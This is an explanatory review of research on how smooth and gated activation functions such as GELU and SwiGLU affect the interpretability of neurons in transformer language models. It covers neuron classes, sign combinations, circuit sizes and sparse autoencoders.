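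A model that predicts text badly will probably also make more grammatical mistakes, so Kong and colleagues added a second control. They clamped the neurons closest to a bell curve until perplexity had risen as much as it did when they clamped the unusual 1%. This took about 20% of the neurons in Qwen, 35–40% in Llama and 50% in Mistral. In Llama, that is at least 5,000 neurons per layer, compared with about 143 of the unusual ones.

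Clamping the unusual neurons caused large drops in accuracy on BLiMP and TSE, two grammar tests made of sentence pairs in which the model should give the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. The drops were smaller in Qwen, and the controls had little effect. In Llama, the clamp made determiners, punctuation and auxiliary verbs harder to predict than the matched control did, but not nouns, main verbs or adjectives. Early layers mattered most, and clamping only the first four raised errors by 20% on words like "ever", which normally need a negative context.

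A neuron in Pythia 1.4B, a GELU model, suggests how negative values could carry grammatical information. Kong and colleagues examined 1,000 random pairs of tokens and found the ten that the neuron separated most, relative to how similar the inputs were. Most of the tokens in these pairs were grammatical words, such as "for" and "the", and in eight of the ten pairs both pre-activations were negative. GELU maps pre-activations of −3 and −0.75, for example, to different outputs that later layers can use, while ReLU maps both to zero.

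A ReLU network could still learn the same distinction. Raising the neuron's bias by 1 would change the two pre-activations to −2 and 0.25, for which ReLU outputs 0 and 0.25. OPT 1.3B, which uses ReLU, is consistent with this, because its unusual neurons depart from the bell curve on the positive side, whereas Pythia's depart on the negative side. But OPT and Pythia also differ in their training data and other parts of their design, so the activation function may not be the only cause. Smooth models also differ from one another. In Llama, the most strongly separated pairs usually have one positive and one negative pre-activation, although the clamp did the most damage in the layers with more pairs in which both are negative.

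One alternative explanation is that the clamp shifts each neuron's average output, which could disrupt later layers even if the negative values carried no information. The controls do not fully rule this out, because they used different neurons. But this is less likely to be the whole explanation, because the errors were concentrated in grammar.

These results are good evidence that existing models use negative values, so an explanation that ignores them may leave out part of how a model handles grammar. The results don't suggest that a ReLU model would be easier to interpret, since it would have to make the same distinctions somewhere. Models can also learn to work without negative values. When Mirzadeh and colleagues switched Falcon and Llama to ReLU and trained them further, the models lost less than two points of accuracy.

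### Two inputs and four sign combinations

Gating complicates the picture further, because either of a gated neuron's two weighted sums can be positive or negative:

| Gate's sum | Second sum | Output with a SiLU gate | Output with a ReLU gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 | 6 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 | −6 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.54 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.54 | 0 |

An investigator has two active cases to explain with a ReLU gate and four with a SiLU gate. With SiLU, a positive output can mean that both sums are positive or that both are negative, and these two cases may happen in quite different texts.

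Gerstner and Schütze looked for a way to describe gated neurons from their weights alone. Each neuron responds to directions in the model's running state, called the residual stream, and adds its output direction back to it. They compared these directions using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Counting cosines beyond ±0.5 as related, they sorted neurons into six classes:

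| Class | Second sum's direction and output | Gate's direction and output | Effect when the gate is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | same | related | adds more of the direction it responds to |
| Conditional enrichment | same | unrelated | strengthens one direction if another is present |
| Depletion | opposite | related | removes the direction it responds to |
| Conditional depletion | opposite | unrelated | weakens one direction if another is present |
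| Proportional change | unrelated | related | adds or removes the gate's direction, depending on the second sum |
| Orthogonal output | unrelated | unrelated | adds a direction unlike either input |

They applied this to 12 models, most with SwiGLU neurons and two, from the Gemma family, with GEGLU. In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons fell outside the last class, with up to 50% in layers 7 to 11, and over 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons. The last few layers tended towards depletion. The other models, including both Gemmas, showed the same broad pattern.

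Older models without gates show a different pattern. In GPT-2, which uses GELU, depletion neurons appear mostly in the earlier layers, and in OPT, which uses ReLU, some early neurons detect a particular token and then suppress it. This is weak evidence that gating changes the roles of neurons more than the choice between ReLU and GELU does. Similarly, gating mattered more than the choice of smooth gate in the modular-addition networks.

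Many gated neurons also use their two inputs to detect the same thing in two ways, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. Suppose a concept lies along (1, 1), the gate responds to (1, 0) and the second sum responds to (0, 1). The two inputs are perpendicular, yet each has a cosine of 0.71 with the concept. Both sums are positive in only a quarter of the plane, while a single sum is positive in half of it, so the neuron can be more selective. A SiLU gate weakens this benefit a little. At (−1, −1), the opposite of the concept, a neuron with a ReLU gate would output zero, but one with a SiLU gate outputs 0.27, compared with 0.73 at (1, 1).

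### When the weights give the wrong sign

For a neuron without a gate, the weights usually show whether it strengthens or weakens what it responds to. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) trained GELU language models with up to 405 million parameters and compared the direction each neuron responds to with the direction it adds. In the largest models, 83% of the neurons pushed against the direction that activated them, compared with half before training. GELU slopes downwards for inputs below −0.75, which could reverse a neuron's response, but its average slope was positive for nearly every neuron in these models.

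A gated neuron multiplies its second sum by the gate value, and with SiLU that value is negative whenever the gate's sum is negative. Suppose a conditional enrichment neuron responds to the direction for "review" and also adds that direction. If "review" is present with a strength of 2 and the gate's sum is −1, the neuron outputs −0.54, so it slightly weakens "review". Oh and colleagues therefore warn that a gated neuron's actual response can differ from what one would expect from its weights.

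*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), which presents a tool for viewing gated neurons, reports that in OLMo-7B, a SwiGLU model, the more closely a neuron's second input matches its output direction, the less often its gate is positive. Neurons that look like enrichment neurons from their weights may therefore weakly do the opposite much of the time. With a ReLU gate, the gate value could never be negative, so a neuron would either act as its weights suggest or output nothing. This is an advantage of ReLU for anyone reading a model's weights, although none of these studies measured how much effort it would save.

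### A neuron that predicts "again"

GLUScope records a neuron's strongest activations separately for each sign combination, using about 20 million tokens of OLMo's training text. One neuron in the model's last layer has an output direction close to the one for "again", while both of its inputs respond to the opposite of "again". The strongest examples for each combination are:

| Gate's sum | Second sum | Output | What the examples have in common |
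|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | positive, up to 3.48 | nothing obvious |
| positive | negative | negative, down to −5.12 | a word like "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" comes next |
| negative | positive | negative | nothing obvious |
| negative | negative | positive, up to 1.58 | "again" comes next, or plausibly could |

The last case is the easiest to understand. It often occurs on "once", as in "once again", and the neuron makes "again" more likely. It accounts for only 17% of tokens, and its outputs are so small that a tool showing only the neuron's largest positive and negative outputs would miss it. The neuron is classed as a depletion neuron based on its weights, so the role that is easiest to understand is the opposite of what its class suggests.

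The second case, on 68% of tokens, is less obviously connected to "again". In their earlier paper, Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the neuron may suppress "again" so that the model predicts a related word such as "instead".

SiLU's output never falls below −0.28, so an output of 1.58 in the last case requires a second sum below about −5.6. The gate contributes only a small negative number, which the second sum amplifies. If the gate used ReLU, the neuron would output zero in these contexts and would not have this role. Training might then have given the role to another neuron, perhaps one with a large positive output that would be easier to find.

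This is a single neuron, which Gerstner and Schütze chose because they expected it to be interpretable. It shows that the negative side of a smooth gate can have a separate, describable role, but not how common such roles are.

### Two readings of one pre-activation

A neuron without a gate can also seem to have two meanings. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, describe one in a small GELU model trained on simple stories. Training had set about 98% of the model's weights to zero. The neuron's highest pre-activations, from 3.5 to 3.9, fall on verbs of speech such as "announced" and "whispered". Its lowest, from −7.2 to −6.4, fall mostly on "is" and "are".

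Only the first of these readings still applies after the activation function. For any pre-activation below −6.4, GELU's output is within about 0.000000001 of zero, so later layers receive practically nothing when the word is "is" or "are". ReLU would have almost the same effect. The neuron's average pre-activation is −2.0, where GELU outputs −0.05. Labels for both ends of the pre-activation range describe what the neuron receives, but its output carries information mainly about the upper end and the dip just below zero.

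The neuron's lowest values, on "is" and "are", may also be partly a side effect of nearby punctuation rather than a sign that the model relies on the neuron to detect those two words. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 most influential of the neuron's 86 non-zero input weights. Six raised the pre-activation on speech verbs, and three lowered it on verbs of thinking, such as "believed". Another seven responded to commas and full stops, which in these stories often come shortly before "is" or "are".

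The same study compared this model with one that had the same architecture but no limit on non-zero weights. It counted a weight as interpretable if a short rule written by a language model predicted when the weight mattered, including on new text. About 9.6% of the non-zero weights in the sparse model met this standard, compared with 1.5% in the ordinary one. Limiting the number of non-zero weights made individual weights easier to describe, with no change to the activation function.

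### Explaining a behaviour with a few hundred neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for circuits, small sets of components that account for a particular behaviour, in Llama 3.1 8B, which has SwiGLU neurons. It compares circuits built from neurons with circuits built from the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned features. If smooth gates made neurons very hard to work with, the neuron circuits should need far more parts than the SAE circuits.

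The main task was subject–verb agreement, for example choosing "have" rather than "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". The researchers scored every neuron's contribution on 300 pairs of sentences and kept the highest scorers as the circuit. To check the circuit on new sentences, they first replaced all the other neurons' activations with averages, which should leave the preference for the right verb intact. Then they replaced only the circuit's activations, which should remove the preference.

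A circuit of about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons passed both checks almost perfectly, and the paper reports that roughly 100 are needed to control the verb. The researchers counted a neuron separately for each word on which it mattered, so the number of different neurons may be smaller. Circuits made of SAE features were about the same size. Tests on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which have GEGLU neurons, gave broadly similar results.

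Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse for two reasons. First, many used the MLP layer's output, which sums the neurons' contributions, instead of the neurons' own activations. No activation function acts separately on each entry of that output, so it has no privileged basis, and its circuits were about 100 times larger than those built from activations. Second, the scoring method mattered. SAE features still did better than activations under Integrated Gradients, but RelP, which holds each SiLU gate factor constant, closed the gap.

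RelP needs an extra correction for gated neurons. Suppose the gate's sum is 3, the second sum is 2, and both are proportional to the input. With the gate factor held at 0.95, the output is 0.95 × 3 × 2 = 5.7. The usual product of gradient and input gives 11.4, because it counts the input's contribution twice, once through each sum. Arora and colleagues therefore halve the gradient at the multiplication. Attribution takes more care for gated neurons than for ReLU neurons, but it works well enough to identify the important ones.

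The task is much narrower than those in the activation sparsity studies. Szatkowski and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B needed about 6,900 active neurons in each layer to keep 99% of its accuracy on a range of tests. A few hundred neurons can be enough for one grammatical choice because the remaining neurons are held at their average activations and only need to provide a suitable background.

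### Reading the neurons in a circuit

A small circuit is easier to explain only if we can name what its parts do. Arora and colleagues tested this with questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", where the model must get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Their method selected 257 neurons for this question. Using automatically generated descriptions, they picked out 23 neurons with particularly meaningful roles and sorted them into six groups, such as neurons related to Texas and neurons that promote the name of a capital.

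Rescaling the activations of a group changed the model's answer in five of the six cases. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state. Suppressing a single neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 such questions. These results are stronger evidence than a description alone because they link the neuron's apparent meaning to its effect.

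Of the 23 neurons, 13 played their role through negative outputs, so someone who looked only at positive activations would have missed them, including the single neuron that changed most answers. The smooth curve is probably not the main reason for these negative outputs, since large ones come from an open gate and a negative second sum, which a ReLU gate would also allow. The researchers described each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, which accounts for the sign of the output but not for all four combinations of inputs.

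Some of the neurons remained hard to interpret. One that contributed to subject–verb agreement was automatically described as responding to a theme of chemical production when positive and to a list of French verb forms when negative. Another responded to plural English subjects when negative and, less clearly, to Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able" when positive. The 23 neurons were also hand-picked from the 257. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

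These results are evidence that smooth or gated neurons can be useful for interpretation. The study included no ReLU model, so it does not show whether these neurons are as clear as ReLU neurons. Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may have let models hold more features without losing sparsity, but they did not test this.

### Whether sparse autoencoders make the choice matter less

An SAE could make the activation function less important, because it does not need features to line up with neurons. Bricken and colleagues computed the strength of each learned feature as

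f = ReLU(Wx + b)

where x is the list of a layer's activations, with a constant subtracted, and W and b are the SAE's own weights and biases. The SAE then multiplies each feature's strength by a learned direction and adds the results to rebuild the activations. Training penalises both the squared error in the rebuilt activations and the total strength of the features, so only a few features are active at once. The SAE's own ReLU gives its features exact zeros, even if the language model uses GELU or SiLU.

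Bricken and colleagues needed a sparse autoencoder (SAE) even though their layer already used ReLU. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on eight billion sets of activations. The features were generally easier to interpret than the layer's 512 neurons. The study had no GELU version for comparison, so we can't tell from it whether ReLU made the SAE's task easier.

A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input through a large set of sparse features, so an investigator can study those features instead of the original neurons and their activation function. But the prediction is only approximate, and the part of the output it misses remains unexplained. SAEs have the same problem, and Arora and colleagues add that SAEs can split one concept into several features, or a feature can fail to activate because a related one activates instead.

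An SAE's approximation errors could matter more for smooth models. Setting a GELU neuron's negative output to zero adds at most 0.03 to the squared error, while doing the same to a positive output of 2 adds 4. Training an SAE on the neurons' activations therefore barely penalizes it for losing small negative values, even though Kong and colleagues found that a few neurons' negative values matter a great deal for grammar. They did not test whether SAEs lose this information, and they cite other work in which SAEs did find grammatical features.

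None of the studies discussed here trained SAEs or transcoders on matched ReLU and smooth models, so they cannot show whether the resulting features would be equally easy to name. In Arora and colleagues' tests on smooth models, circuits made of SAE features were no smaller than circuits made of neurons. Working directly with neurons avoids the approximation that SAEs and transcoders introduce, but requires dealing with negative values and, in a gated model, all four sign combinations.
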